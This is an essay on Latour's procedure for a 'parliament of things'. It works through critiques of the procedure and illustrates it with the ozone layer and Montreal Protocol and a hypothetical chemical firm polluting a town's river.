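Lash's criticism of Latour is more useful here. He points out that Latour asks social scientists to follow objects and trace their connections, which is closer to a detective's work than a judge's. An assembly needs both kinds of work, because tracing a river's connections may identify ten people with something to say about it, but the members still have to decide whom to believe.

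### Do scientists keep a privileged seat?

If things can be right or wrong witnesses only through tests, the people who run the tests have an advantage. Antolínez traces how Latour's view of these people changed. In a 1997 essay on Plato, Latour accused experts of using reason to silence the crowd. In the later book *Cogitamus*, he compared them to the gatekeepers of old abbeys, who kept quiet inside and chattered to visitors. He meant that experts hide the uncertainty of research from the public. The parliament of things gave scientists a better role, as translators between things and people.

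In a 2020 lecture, Latour said the parliament "was a way to give a voice to scientists" and had never been meant to give one to non-humans. He thought things could talk coherently only through scientists. Yet he also said in the lecture that activists, artists, citizens and politicians represent non-humans. Antolínez doubts that these groups do so as well as scientists. He thinks politicians should listen to climate scientists as much as to ecological activists, but does not consider what the two groups say equivalent.

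Scientists should have more say than others about what a thing does, provided they have studied it and others can check their work. They should not have more say about what is good for the thing or what the assembly ought to do about it, because their instruments do not measure either. Chauvel could say how much clay there was at the forest's edge, but a rubber tapper had as much right as Chauvel to speak on whether Brazil should protect the forest.

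Antolínez sees two further problems with relying on scientists. Many people no longer trust them, and there are far too few researchers to represent everything that needs a spokesperson. He proposes that experts also train other people to do some of the work. His examples are exhibitions, citizen science and the mapping of controversies, in which students or citizens chart who disagrees with whom about a technical question.

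The Boa Vista expedition suggests how far this could go. A beginner can learn to match a clod of earth to a colour chart, because the chart supplies the colours for comparison. Texture is harder to judge. Latour could tell pure clay from pure sand with his fingers, but not the mixtures in between, on which the dispute depended. Training could therefore enable many more people to collect and check evidence, while specialists would still make the difficult judgements. It might also reduce distrust, since people who have taken samples themselves have less need to take a scientist's word.

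### A checklist for judging a spokesperson

An assembly can put the following questions to anyone who asks to speak for a thing.

1. *What exactly do you speak for?* "The river" may mean the water, the trout or the whole valley. Ask what the description leaves out, and whether someone else should speak for that.
2. *Are you telling us what the thing does, or what is good for it?* Tests can settle only the first kind of claim, and any member may challenge the second.
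3. *How much of it have you examined?* A delegate who has sampled one stretch of forest edge should not speak for the whole Amazon without explaining why the rest is similar.
4. *Can somebody else retrace your steps?* Ask for the records, the samples and the location. If a delegate can't provide them, the assembly may still listen, but it should treat the claim as an opinion.
5. *What result would make you withdraw the claim?* Find out whether the thing has had a real chance to produce that result. If it hasn't, run a small test before making any decision that would be hard to reverse.
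6. *Which people who know the thing well disagree with you?* Invite at least one of them, and ask which step of the evidence they dispute.
7. *Who appointed you, who pays you and who can remove you?* If the answer is the same person or company each time, appoint a second delegate who depends on somebody else.
8. *What have you got wrong before?* A delegate who has corrected a mistake in public can explain how it came to light. For a delegate who has never made a prediction that could fail, set a date on which the assembly will compare the claim with what has happened.

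## Latour's procedure for admitting and ranking new members

Testing a spokesperson helps an assembly decide whom to believe about a river or a gas, but the members must still decide whether to admit it, on what terms and to whose disadvantage. Latour (2004) sets out a procedure for these decisions in *Politics of Nature*, where he calls anything that might join the collective a candidate. Nehrlich (2005), in *Politics of Nature part 2*, a summary of the book, gives the examples of prions, the misshapen proteins that cause mad cow disease, and workers who form a union. Both start outside the collective. Somebody then speaks for them, and the members decide how far to change their existing arrangements.

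### Why Latour replaces facts and values

Latour argues that the words "fact" and "value" each cover two jobs, which people need to do at different times. He therefore objects to the usual division of labour, in which scientists establish the facts, and citizens and politicians then apply their values.

A "fact" can be an early result that puzzles the researchers, or settled knowledge that nobody has a reason to question. An expert who presents an early result as settled knowledge ends the discussion too soon. A "value" judgement likewise combines asking who is affected with ranking what matters most. Under the old division between facts and values, people do both only after the scientists have finished. *Regrounding the Commons* (Ahern, 2020), a thesis on the book, quotes Latour's example of cloning, in which people can ask whether anyone should clone mammals only after laboratories have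 already cloned sheep and mice.

Latour separates the four jobs and regroups them. Each becomes a requirement, given here as a rule in plain words.

| Requirement | Rule | Old category | New power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Do not cut down the list of candidates before investigating them | Facts | Taking into account |
| Consultation | Do not leave out anyone who may have something to say about a candidate | Values | Taking into account |
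| Hierarchy | Compare the candidate with existing members and look for one ranking that has a place for them all | Values | Putting in order |
| Institution | Once the candidate has a place, stop questioning it for the time being | Facts | Putting in order |

Latour gives the power to answer "How many are we?" to a first house and the power to answer "Can we live together?" to a second. Neither house may do the other's work. The first cannot exclude a candidate on the grounds that admitting it would be expensive, and the second cannot rank a candidate until the first has heard its spokespersons.

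Consultation includes people affected by a decision as well as experts. In Ahern's example, an assembly deciding whether a drug should be legal would hear from regulators, drug companies and doctors, but also from people who use the drug and Black Americans whose communities have suffered from the "war on drugs". It would not have to hear from everyone on every subject. On the weedkiller glyphosate, Ahern would call farmers, cancer specialists and people who know about soil, but probably not dermatologists.

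Ahern explains that instituted facts come at the end of this process, after the ranking. A critic could fairly ask whether a majority might vote away an inconvenient fact. Latour can answer that the rejected thing will keep having effects and force the collective to reconsider, but people may have been hurt by then.

The difficulty arises because institution covers two decisions. The collective decides whether to accept a claim, such as that asbestos causes cancer, and whether to go on living with the thing itself, for instance by allowing asbestos in new buildings. Latour joins these decisions deliberately, but an assembly would do better to keep them separate. Evidence should settle the first, even if the answer is expensive to act on. All the members should make the second, which depends on the ranking.

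### The third power and the candidates turned away

Latour adds a third power, to follow up, which means tracking what happens after each decision and using the results in the next round. Philobiblon's *Notes from Bruno Latour Politics and Nature* reproduces his summary, which defines the collective by its "learning curve" and calls follow-up "the art of governing without mastery". He sees a new role for the state in this work. Officials would keep the records, stop the two houses from interfering with each other and judge whether the collective had learned anything from the last round, but they would not decide which candidates deserve a place.

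Follow-up is especially important for candidates that the collective turns away. Latour calls them "provisional enemies", according to Ahern. They stay outside for now, but nobody may declare that they don't exist or that the question is closed for good. *Naturphilosophie Redivivus*, a philosophical critique of the book, quotes a long passage in which Latour describes two groups beyond the collective's borders: entities that the members have decided not to be interested in, and "appellants", who demand to be let in.

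Latour's example is road deaths, which numbered about 8,000 a year in France when he wrote. Nehrlich quotes him as saying that France had ranked fast driving and alcohol above these deaths, and that "for the time being" the rapid use of cars was worth more to the country than 8,000 innocent lives. No parliament had voted for that ranking, but Latour wanted people to state it openly so that they could argue about it. The ranking later changed. From 2003 France installed automatic speed cameras and enforced its drink-driving laws more strictly, and within about ten years annual deaths had fallen below 3,500.

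The dead could not appeal, so others had to do it for them, such as bereaved families, doctors and the officials who kept the accident statistics. A collective that rejects a candidate should therefore record its reasons and the harm it expects, and name somebody to reopen the case if the harm turns out to be greater.

### What each profession contributes

Latour wants scientists, politicians, economists and moralists to work in both houses, because each profession notices something that the others tend to miss. He therefore does not leave detecting new things to scientists alone or ranking them to politicians alone.

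| Profession | In taking into account | In putting in order |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Build instruments that detect candidates nobody has noticed | Invent substitutes that make a compromise easier |
| Politicians | Sense which excluded groups could cause trouble, and bring the parties together | Strike compromises and close the list of members |
| Economists | Trace how people and goods depend on one another | Express unlike costs and benefits in a common measure |
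| Moralists | Look for anyone or anything the others have left out | Insist on one ranking for all, and defend the right of appeal |

The moralist's job changes most. Ahern compares the moralist to a gadfly who keeps telling the assembly that some voices are missing. This is different from laying down non-negotiable principles. Nehrlich mentions the kind of moralist who would reject a whole project if it killed a single snail, and who ends discussion as effectively as a scientist who dismisses every moral argument as unobjective.

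Economists have a more modest job than in many governments. In Nehrlich's summary, they supply rough estimates of the trade-offs. The assembly can use these estimates to compare options, but it still has to decide how much it values a life or a species, and a number can make that decision seem already made.

### Working rules from the 1994 outline

*Politics of Nature* divides the powers but gives little advice on how to use them day to day. Latour's 1994 outline is more practical and contains four working rules.

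1. *Use one forum.* Scientists and politicians may each follow a question into the other's territory. A politician can ask which of two rival soil studies a policy relies on. A scientist can ask what the politicians promised in return for the funding.
2. *Run each decision as a recorded experiment.* What the assembly tests is a package of particular scientific results, values and regulations. It writes down what it expects, then compares this with what happens.
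3. *Start small.* Manufacturers build a prototype before they build a factory, and they have procedures for each increase in scale. Latour wanted the same for development projects.
4. *Avoid irreversible choices at the wrong scale.* The assembly should not commit a whole region on the strength of a few plots. Latour adds a converse rule, that nobody should call an experiment into question at the wrong time, before it has had a chance to produce a result.

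The second rule is the easiest to adopt, because any council or ministry can write down its predictions. The third has a limit that Latour does not discuss. A country can test a pasture on ten hectares, but it can't confine a released gas to a small part of the atmosphere.

Latour later became more hopeful about such methods. In the interview *L'alternative compositionniste*, fifteen years after the outline, he said that the politics of nature no longer took place in secret, because the odd idea of a parliament of things had become fairly common sense.

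### The ozone layer, step by step

The reviewer for Times Higher Education thought *Politics of Nature* lacked convincing case studies. The dispute over the ozone layer can supply one, though this illustration is not Latour's own. *Naturphilosophie Redivivus* points out that he often wrote about another environmental negotiation, the 1997 climate conference in Kyoto.

**Perplexity.** In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These gases are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland argued that they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in two reactions:

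- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. In a 1979 report, the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual loss of roughly 16 percent. It lowered that estimate to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 percent in 1984. An assembly that closed the question in 1984 would have treated ozone loss as a minor problem.

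In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a much larger loss, which no model had predicted. October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, to about 200. A NASA satellite had also recorded very low values, but its software flagged readings below 180 units as probable errors, and the satellite researchers had not yet worked out what the readings meant. The rule of perplexity forbids setting a candidate aside because it looks too strange, which is what the software did.

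**Consultation.** The six delegates at Latour's ozone meeting in *We Have Never Been Modern* speak for the ozone hole, Monsanto, its workers, New Hampshire's voters, polar weather and the state. He offers the list only as an example, but a consultation would have to extend it. It omits DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which made about a quarter of the world's supply. The newspaper story at the start of the book mentions poorer countries, ecologists, the rights of future generations and the right to development, none of which has a delegate at the meeting. Omitting poorer countries would have mattered, because few households in India and China had a refrigerator in 1987 and neither government signed that year's treaty. They joined in the early 1990s, after richer countries had set up a fund to help pay for replacing CFCs.

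The delegate for polar meteorology had a serious case. In the newspaper story, meteorologists disagree with the chemists and blame natural cycles. Some researchers thought air poor in ozone was rising from below, and that chlorine therefore had little to do with the hole. In August and September 1987, a NASA research aircraft flew into the hole from Punta Arenas, Chile. On 16 September, its instruments measured a sharp rise in chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) where the ozone fell.

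The meteorologists had lost the main argument, but they were right that weather matters. Chlorine does so much damage over Antarctica because the winter there is cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere, and reactions on these clouds turn chlorine into a form that attacks ozone. In 2002 and 2019, an unusually warm stratosphere kept the ozone hole small. The assembly would have been wrong to dismiss the meteorologists' delegate after the flights.

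**Hierarchy.** Few people wanted to give up refrigerators, so governments had to rank the uses of CFCs. In 1978 the United States stopped most use in spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American consumption, because pump sprays and other propellants could do the same job. This step also came fairly close to Latour's third working rule, because it showed in one country and one industry that people could manage without the gases.

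Economists and chemists helped with the ranking. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that unchecked growth in CFCs would cause more than 150 million extra cases of skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. Chemical companies developed hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do the same work but damage ozone much less. Asthma inhalers ranked so high that governments let manufacturers keep using CFCs in them for years after banning most other uses.

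**Institution.** On 16 September 1987, the day of the aircraft's measurement, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which came into force in 1989. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates did not discuss the Antarctic hole because nobody had yet proved what caused it. They relied on the global forecasts instead, so Latour's delegate for the ozone hole would have had little to contribute.

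The governments thus set a rule for CFCs before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. If the governments had waited for scientists to agree, manufacturers would have had more time to expand production. This is a good reason to separate the two decisions that Latour combines in the fourth step.

**Follow-up.** The protocol required governments to review its limits at least every four years from 1990, using reports from expert panels. They soon had reason to tighten the limits, because the 50 percent cut agreed in 1987 would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without stopping it. The table lists the main decisions and the dates for developed countries. Developing countries got later deadlines, including 2010 for ending CFCs.

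| Meeting | Cuts in CFCs | Other gases |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze at 1986 levels from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% from 1998 | Halons, used in fire extinguishers, frozen from 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 | Carbon tetrachloride to end by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% by 1994, 100% by 1996 | Halons to end by 1994 and HCFCs by 2030 |
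| Montreal, 1997 | Licences for imports and exports | Methyl bromide, a pesticide, to end by 2005 |
| Beijing, 1999 | No change | Limits on the production of HCFCs |
| Kigali, 2016 | No change | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to fall 85% by 2036 in most developed countries |

The last column shows that membership is provisional. HCFCs gained a place in 1987 as a substitute for CFCs and lost it in 1992, when governments agreed to phase them out too. HFCs then replaced both. They do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments restricted them in Kigali. The early negotiators had not judged substitutes by their effect on the climate.

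Follow-up also detected new emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11. In 2018 researchers reported that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than it should have been, although countries had reported almost no production. A 2019 study that Ahern cites traced much of the new gas to eastern China, and emissions dropped again soon afterwards. The official reports alone would not have revealed the problem, so the people who follow up a decision need their own measurements.

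By the 2022 scientific assessment, governments had phased out nearly 99 percent of the controlled substances. The assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

Governments achieved this without Latour's procedure, so their success does not show that the procedure works. Their problem was also unusually easy, because there were few producers, and substitutes cost less than expected. The case does show that all the steps are feasible, and that negotiators may take them out of order in practice.

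### What happens when an assembly skips a step

CFCs first came into use without much perplexity. In 1930 the chemist Thomas Midgley inhaled one of them and blew out a candle in front of the American Chemical Society to show that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable, which made it a great improvement on the refrigerants of the time. Nobody asked where it would go after it leaked. It would be harsh to blame Midgley, since the knowledge needed to answer that question came decades later. But manufacturers went on to fill millions of refrigerators and spray cans with CFCs after testing for only those two dangers, and the choice was irreversible because some of these gases stay in the air for about a century.

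Asbestos is a worse case, because there were warnings. Nehrlich quotes Latour's account of how a "perfect substance", inert, effective and profitable, became a tangled problem of law, hygiene and risk. People counted causing cancer among its properties only after dozens of alerts and scandals. Workers who breathed in the dust would have been obvious people to consult, and an assembly that had heard them early could have tried to confirm what they said.

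Governments that skip the ranking still end up with one. On the French roads, people keep driving fast and others keep dying, but nobody has to defend the result. Ahern gives plastic as another example. Its users have in effect put convenience above the harm to marine life without any assembly deciding that they should.

An assembly can also fail by never reaching the fourth step. Drawing on the work of the historian Naomi Oreskes, Ahern recounts how tobacco companies paid for studies that prolonged the argument over whether cigarettes cause cancer. They exploited the rule of perplexity, since a company can always ask for one more study. This is the main weakness in Latour's procedure that a well-funded opponent could exploit, and his only defence against it is the general duty to close the debate at some point. An assembly could require anyone who wants more time to say what result would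 change the decision and who will bear the harm in the meantime.

### What Latour leaves open

Latour does not say who convenes the assembly. For the ozone layer, the convener was the United Nations Environment Programme, which organised a research plan in 1977 and ran the treaty negotiations from 1982. The convener influences everything that follows by sending the first invitations, and an industry association would probably have invited different participants. A collective could reduce this influence by letting any group that meets a low threshold of signatures or evidence put a candidate on the agenda.

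He also gives no rule for counting votes. In the 1994 outline he writes of minorities losing a vote, so he expects voting, but he doesn't say whether the delegate for polar meteorology has as many votes as the delegate for New Hampshire. If every delegate has one vote, whoever decides how many things have delegates can decide the result. An organiser who wanted strict limits on CFCs could seat separate delegates for the stratosphere, the plankton and the penguins.

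The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem by giving votes only to governments. They try to reach consensus on tighter limits, and if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can bind the rest. In 1987 this majority also had to represent at least half of total consumption of the controlled gases, which favoured the countries that used the most. Since 1990 it has had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. To control a new gas, each government has to ratify an amendment. Scientists have no vote, but governments have to base their reviews on the scientists' assessments. An assembly of things could copy this arrangement, with specialists reporting on what a thing does and a smaller group of accountable members voting on what to do about it.

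Latour also gives no test for when consultation has gone far enough to close a debate. He requires the collective to close each round, but moralists may always point to someone who is missing. Ahern shares political theorist Kerry Whiteside's complaint that the procedure has no identifiable end, whereas an election ends with a representative whom voters can name and hold responsible. Critics also ask whether the procedure takes enough account of unequal power, which would affect all three gaps.

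The gaps matter more if the book is read as a constitution, which is how Latour presents it, because a constitution needs voting rules. The reviewer for History of Anthropology Review calls the book "a Catholic liberal reformer's attempt at a utopian tract" but suggests that anthropologists can also read it as teaching a method for adding new actors to the collective. Such a method can leave the voting rules to each assembly.

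An assembly that adopts the procedure should therefore settle these matters before it discusses its first candidate, while nobody knows whom the rules will favour. To close a debate, it could borrow from the ozone treaty and set one date for the decision and another for its review. A delegate who thinks the decision comes too soon then knows when it will be reviewed and what evidence to collect by then.

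## Whether the procedure can deal with power and conflict

An assembly can give every delegate the same rights and still favour whoever has the most money. Suppose a chemical firm discharges a solvent into a river that supplies drinking water to a town downstream. The assembly seats a delegate for the firm and a hydrologist for the river, and either may challenge evidence or ask for more time. But the firm can pay for ten studies, while the hydrologist can afford only one water sample a month. The firm also employs 800 people in the town, and its delegate can hint outside the assembly that the owners could move those jobs to their plant abroad.

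Latour's political critics doubt that his procedure can cope with a case like this, but they locate the fault in different places.

### Who gets hurt

In a 1993 essay, excerpted in STS Infrastructures' *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, Langdon Winner complained of "an almost total disregard for the social consequences of technological choice". His main target was the social construction of technology, a school of research that describes the groups that argued over a design to explain why it beat its rivals.

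In an earlier essay, from 1980, Winner gave a good example of what such research can miss. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvested a row of tomatoes in one pass, and plant breeders produced tougher tomatoes that could survive it. The machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. A historian who explained the machine by the people who shaped it would write about engineers, breeders and big growers, but would hardly mention the pickers, because they had no say in the design.

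Brey sorts Winner's criticism into four complaints, which do not all reach actor-network theory equally.

| Complaint | How far it reaches actor-network theory |
|---|---|
| It neglects what technologies do to people afterwards | Partly. Objects can have effects that nobody intended, but many studies stop once the network is stable |
| It neglects groups that had no say, and the struggles that set the agenda | Strongly, when a study follows only the network's builders, as Star also objected |
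| It looks for causes only in what the visible groups do | Partly. It adds things to the groups, but distrusts explanations such as class or culture |
| It takes no moral or political position | Strongly, because neutrality is a rule of the method |

Brey replies that these complaints mostly concern the scope of the research. A study of how engineers developed a harvester can leave out the pickers and still be correct. Only the complaint about deeper causes is about the quality of the explanations. He also thinks that Akrich and Latour's idea of a "script" gives the theory a way to find excluded groups. A script is the set of expectations about users that designers build into an object. The harvester's script, for instance, assumed a grower with a lot of land and capital. A philosopher can use such a study and then drop the rule of symmetry to say who gained and who lost.

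This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't work for the parliament of things. A sociologist can describe a dispute and leave the judgement to somebody else, but an assembly has to decide whether the firm may go on using the river. Latour gives his moralists the job of noticing who is missing, but no standard for deciding whose harm matters more. *Travels without a donkey* (Turner, 2015) quotes Latour's statement that "no moral principle is superior to the procedure" by which the collective builds its common world. So if the firm can skew the procedure in its favour, the town has no higher principle to appeal to.

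### Where the firm's power comes from

Latour set out his view of power in a 1986 essay, *The Powers of Association*. One of his examples was Amin Gemayel, then president of Lebanon, who officially held power but could do little with it because few people acted on his orders. An order takes effect only when other people carry it out, and each of them may have a different reason for doing so. Latour concluded that "power" sums up the result of this cooperation and cannot explain why people cooperate.

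*What has become of critique?*, a defence of the critical sociology that Latour attacks, accepts much of this. It agrees that calling an institution powerful explains little about how it gets its way, and it approves of Latour's advice to answer vague talk of systems and empires by asking which buildings and offices they operate in. In the river case, somebody could ask why the town council listens to the firm. The answer might include business taxes, the mortgages of 800 employees, a law that lets the owners move their money abroad, and a discharge permit that nobody has reviewed for twenty years. The council could change some of these things, unlike "corporate power" in general.

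The defence of critical sociology disagrees with Latour about words such as "capitalism" and "patriarchy", which he treats as labels that save researchers the trouble of finding out what happened. If interviews, pay records and crime surveys all show women at a disadvantage, researchers can call this pattern patriarchy without imagining a hidden force behind it. A researcher who refuses to use the word may study a hundred workplaces as if each were a separate case.

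Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, makes a stronger claim in *Critical Constructivism*. He accepts that many groups shape a design, but he thinks actor-network theory cannot explain why some of them have so much more influence than others. The theory measures an actor's power by the number of effective associations the actor can mobilise, whereas Feenberg thinks capitalism determines in advance who can mobilise them. Following Karl Marx, he argues that this doesn't require owners to be greedy or malicious. A manager who paid to clean the solvent out of the waste water might lose customers to a competitor who didn't, so even a kind manager may leave it in.

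He calls managers' freedom to make such decisions without answering to workers or neighbours "operational autonomy". In his account, this autonomy has also affected science. Bodies of technical experts developed inside institutions run by managers, and they routinely favoured business when the evidence could not settle a question. If he is right, the firm would have an advantage even if it paid for no studies, because the accepted methods for judging a hazard may already favour it.

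In *Modernity Theory and Technology Studies*, Feenberg says the method's general effect is to turn class and culture from explanations into things that need explaining. Latour would agree and call this an achievement. But the two positions are closer than either side suggests, because the result of one dispute can be a cause in the next. The firm gained its laboratory, lawyers and permit through earlier alliances that somebody could trace, and all three now give it an advantage in the assembly. So Latour can be right that power needs explaining, and Feenberg can also be right that an assembly has to take account of power before anyone speaks.

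The two approaches also suggest different remedies, and the town needs both. By tracing the firm's connections, the council can learn which permit to review. Knowing that firms in many towns make the same threat to leave, it can also see that its own power is limited and that a national rule on solvents would weaken the threat across the country.

### Equal seats in an unequal society

*Naturphilosophie Redivivus* takes a similar objection from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. Hegel imagines two people who fight until one submits and has to work on natural things for the other's benefit. The two then relate to nature differently. The paper concludes that nobody can understand how people treat nature without understanding how they treat each other, and that formal equality between people and things would do little to restrain a capitalist economy. It adds that Latour breaks "nature"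 up into countless actors but doesn't do the same for "man" or "society", which people too readily blame for ecological damage as if everyone were equally responsible.

That last criticism isn't quite fair, since Latour's ozone meeting has separate delegates for Monsanto and its workers. The point about formal equality is harder to answer. At the chemical plant, some employees handle the solvent every day while shareholders in another country receive the profits. If the workers get a delegate, that delegate sits opposite the employer who decides whether they keep their jobs, so the workers may say less about the solvent than they know.

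### What the losing side can appeal to

Feenberg also objects to treating winners and losers alike. Actor-network theory describes a scientific fact as a claim that has survived trials and gained enough support. Suppose the firm's experts prevail and their claim that the solvent is harmless becomes accepted as fact. Residents who still believe it is making them ill would normally appeal to the truth about the river, or to justice. On Feenberg's reading, the theory leaves them no grounds to resist, because it treats truth and justice as outcomes of the contest they lost.

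Kochan (2006) defends the strong programme's rule that winners and losers need the same kind of explanation. This gives the residents some protection, because a historian who follows the rule has to take their reasons as seriously as those of the firm's chemists, instead of assuming from the start that the residents panicked.

But a claim can be taken seriously without being right. The residents may be able to use the solvent's recalcitrance to reopen the dispute over the facts later, but they can't use it to argue against a firm that admits the harm and offers to pay for it, or that says the jobs are worth a few illnesses. To answer such a firm, they need a principle, such as that nobody may poison other people's water for profit.

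Turner also sees a danger for science. He thinks that once the only question is what kind of world people want, there is always a risk of Lysenkoism. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, rejected genetics with Stalin's support, and many geneticists lost their jobs or their lives as a result. Latour has often dismissed such comparisons as misreadings. The danger is another reason to use evidence alone to decide whether the solvent causes illness, before anyone votes on what to do about it.

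### Latour's case against the critics

In *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, Latour (2004) answered the complaint by asking what his critics' own methods had achieved. His main evidence was a memo in which Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist, acknowledged that the scientific debate on global warming was closing against his party but advised its politicians to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue".

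This troubled Latour because he had spent years showing how uncertain facts are while scientists are still working on them. He had wanted to stop people from treating unfinished science as settled, and now lobbyists were using a similar argument against good science. He asked why he found it so hard to say simply that global warming is a fact. In 1997, Brey had already cited evidence that powerful groups could use constructivist studies for their own purposes, but found no convincing evidence that such studies mainly helped the weak.

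Latour then accused critical sociologists of a trick. When people say a god or a work of art moves them, critics reply that the object does nothing and those people are projecting their own wishes onto it. When people say they act freely, critics reply that class, race or genes drive them. According to Latour, critics can always claim to be right this way, and they never apply either argument to the things they value themselves. He compared this habit to conspiracy theory, which also assumes that powerful agents are secretly behind everything people say.

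He proposed studying "matters of concern" instead, meaning facts together with all the people, instruments and institutions that support them. "The critic is not the one who debunks, but the one who assembles," he wrote. In the town, a critic of the older kind would point out who paid for the firm's studies. Latour's critic would bring anglers, doctors, plant workers and a second laboratory together around the hydrologist's measurements, so the finding no longer depended on one person taking one sample a month.

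Both jobs need doing. Knowing who paid for a study helps the assembly decide where to look for an error, though it doesn't prove the study wrong. *What has become of critique?* also finds Latour's school inconsistent. Callon advises sociologists to study how economic models help to create markets, rather than denounce economists for oversimplifying society. Critical sociologists also try to win allies and change society, yet Latour denounces them. To be consistent, the school would have to either study both groups or criticise both.

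### What the laboratory studies would have taught

Turner, a sociologist at Warwick, greatly admires Latour's studies of laboratories and of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. In his view, Latour stayed disciplined in those books because he had to keep following actual scientists, lawyers and files. Turner finds no such discipline in the political writings, which he thinks rely mainly on metaphors and diagrams. According to Turner, Latour introduces the "modern constitution" as a figure of speech and later claims to have discovered it. He likewise regroups facts and values in a diagram, then presents the result as a new political order. The final scheme assigns six tasks to each of four professions, giving 24 job descriptions. This reminds Turner of Talcott Parsons, an American sociologist known for elaborate schemes of this kind.

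Turner grants that the two powers reveal something about real policy, for example in the dispute over mad cow disease. A procedure can also work well even if its author invented it rather than drawing it from existing practice. But after Turner's criticism, Latour's procedure can no longer be defended on the grounds that his constitution merely writes down what people already do, so its defenders have to show that it works in use.

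According to New Left Review's *Latour's Metamorphosis*, Latour's early research found that scientific dissenters cannot succeed alone and have to recruit researchers, funders and publics. In *Science in Action* (1987), an imaginary sceptic who doubts a published result visits the laboratory, sees the instrument produce the result, and must then either give in or find the money for a laboratory at least as good. This matters for the firm and the river because the constitution in *Politics of Nature* gives every candidate the right to a hearing but doesn't say who will pay for the river's laboratory.

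### From a common world to an ecological class

In his last years Latour wrote much more directly about conflict. Dissent's *Material World* notes that *Down to Earth* (2018) may have surprised readers of his earlier work with its opening argument about elites who spend lavishly on denying climate change. Latour suspected that these elites had understood the danger and decided to protect themselves instead of sharing the planet with everyone else. He was explaining their behavior by class interest, a kind of explanation he used to warn against.

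Latour wrote *On the Emergence of an Ecological Class* with the Danish sociologist Nikolaj Schultz, and it appeared in English in November 2022, a month after Latour's death. A reviewer in the London Review of Books observes that his idea of ecology became narrower as the effects of global heating grew worse. Latour and Schultz argue that older class struggles were about who controlled production and how to share its output, while the new struggle is about whether production leaves the earth fit to live on. They do not assume that an ecological class already exists, because people have to build it by working out what they depend on and who threatens it. Latour can therefore use the word "class" without giving up his view that groups have to be made.

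This improves on the two houses because it allows that some participants are opponents and may remain so. In the town, it would also show how awkward the divisions are, since an employee who drinks the water and pays a mortgage from the firm's wages has interests on both sides.

Noortje Marres, a former doctoral student of Latour's, argues that he should have learned more from feminist political theory. Her article, a version of her *How to Turn Politics Around*, appeared in *Science, Technology, & Human Values* in 2023. She draws on Carole Pateman, who argued that modern representative government divided life in two. Men governed in public, while feeding, cleaning and caring counted as private and therefore unpolitical. Marres finds it painfully funny that Latour and Schultz tell readers to learn how to be dependent, when most women grew up being expected to be exactly that. In the river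 case, people who carry bottled water upstairs and look after sick children do much of the work of living with the pollution. An assembly could easily treat this work as private and appoint nobody to speak about it.

Marres also no longer assumes, as she and Latour once did, that people caught up in the same problem will have to deal with each other because none of them can carry on as before. Her example is the "fifteen-minute city", in which residents can reach shops and services on foot or by bicycle. It suits those who can afford to live in the centre, but others have to move further out and may then need a car to get to work. The two groups affect each other every day but may never meet to discuss it. Marres concludes that disputes become public only if journalists, courts, museums, universities and activists provide the occasion.

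The largest gap in Latour's procedure is that it only sets out what delegates must do once they have arrived, and a firm may do better by staying away.

### The firm and the river, step by step

The procedure's rules give the hydrologist some real advantages, but the firm can exploit every step.

| Step | What the firm can do | What the procedure offers | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Hide bad results and publish good ones | A duty to investigate the solvent | A public register of every study before it begins, and publication of all results |
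| Consultation | Send well-paid experts, while its workers keep quiet | A duty to hear everyone affected | Money for the river's delegate and protection for workers who testify |
| Hierarchy | Threaten to close the plant | A ranking that members must defend in public | A minimum that nobody can bargain away, such as safe drinking water, and support for workers if the plant closes |
| Institution | Ask for one more study | A duty to close the debate | A deadline, with reduced discharges at the firm's expense until then |
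| Follow-up | Measure its own discharges | A review of the results | Independent measurements and penalties that a court can enforce |

A legal settlement in the United States shows that several of these additions can work. DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1984 the company found PFOA in local tap water but did not tell the residents. They sued in 2001, and DuPont agreed in a 2004 settlement to pay for water filters and research into the health effects. Lawyers for both sides jointly chose three epidemiologists to judge the evidence. About 69,000 people received up to $400 each for giving blood samples and medical histories.

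By 2012 the three scientists had found a probable link between PFOA and six diseases, including kidney cancer and testicular cancer. DuPont had agreed beforehand that if they found such a link, it would not dispute that PFOA could cause the disease. In 2017 DuPont and a company it had spun off agreed to pay about $671 million to settle roughly 3,500 claims.

DuPont paid for science that both sides accepted, because it did not choose the scientists alone and could not reject their answer. The arrangement still had serious faults. The residents waited seven or eight years for the findings, and nobody undid the exposure of the previous decades. DuPont took part only because the residents had sued, which they could do as people with injuries of their own. A delegate who speaks for a river usually has no right to sue.

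## How to hold an assembly with non-human delegates

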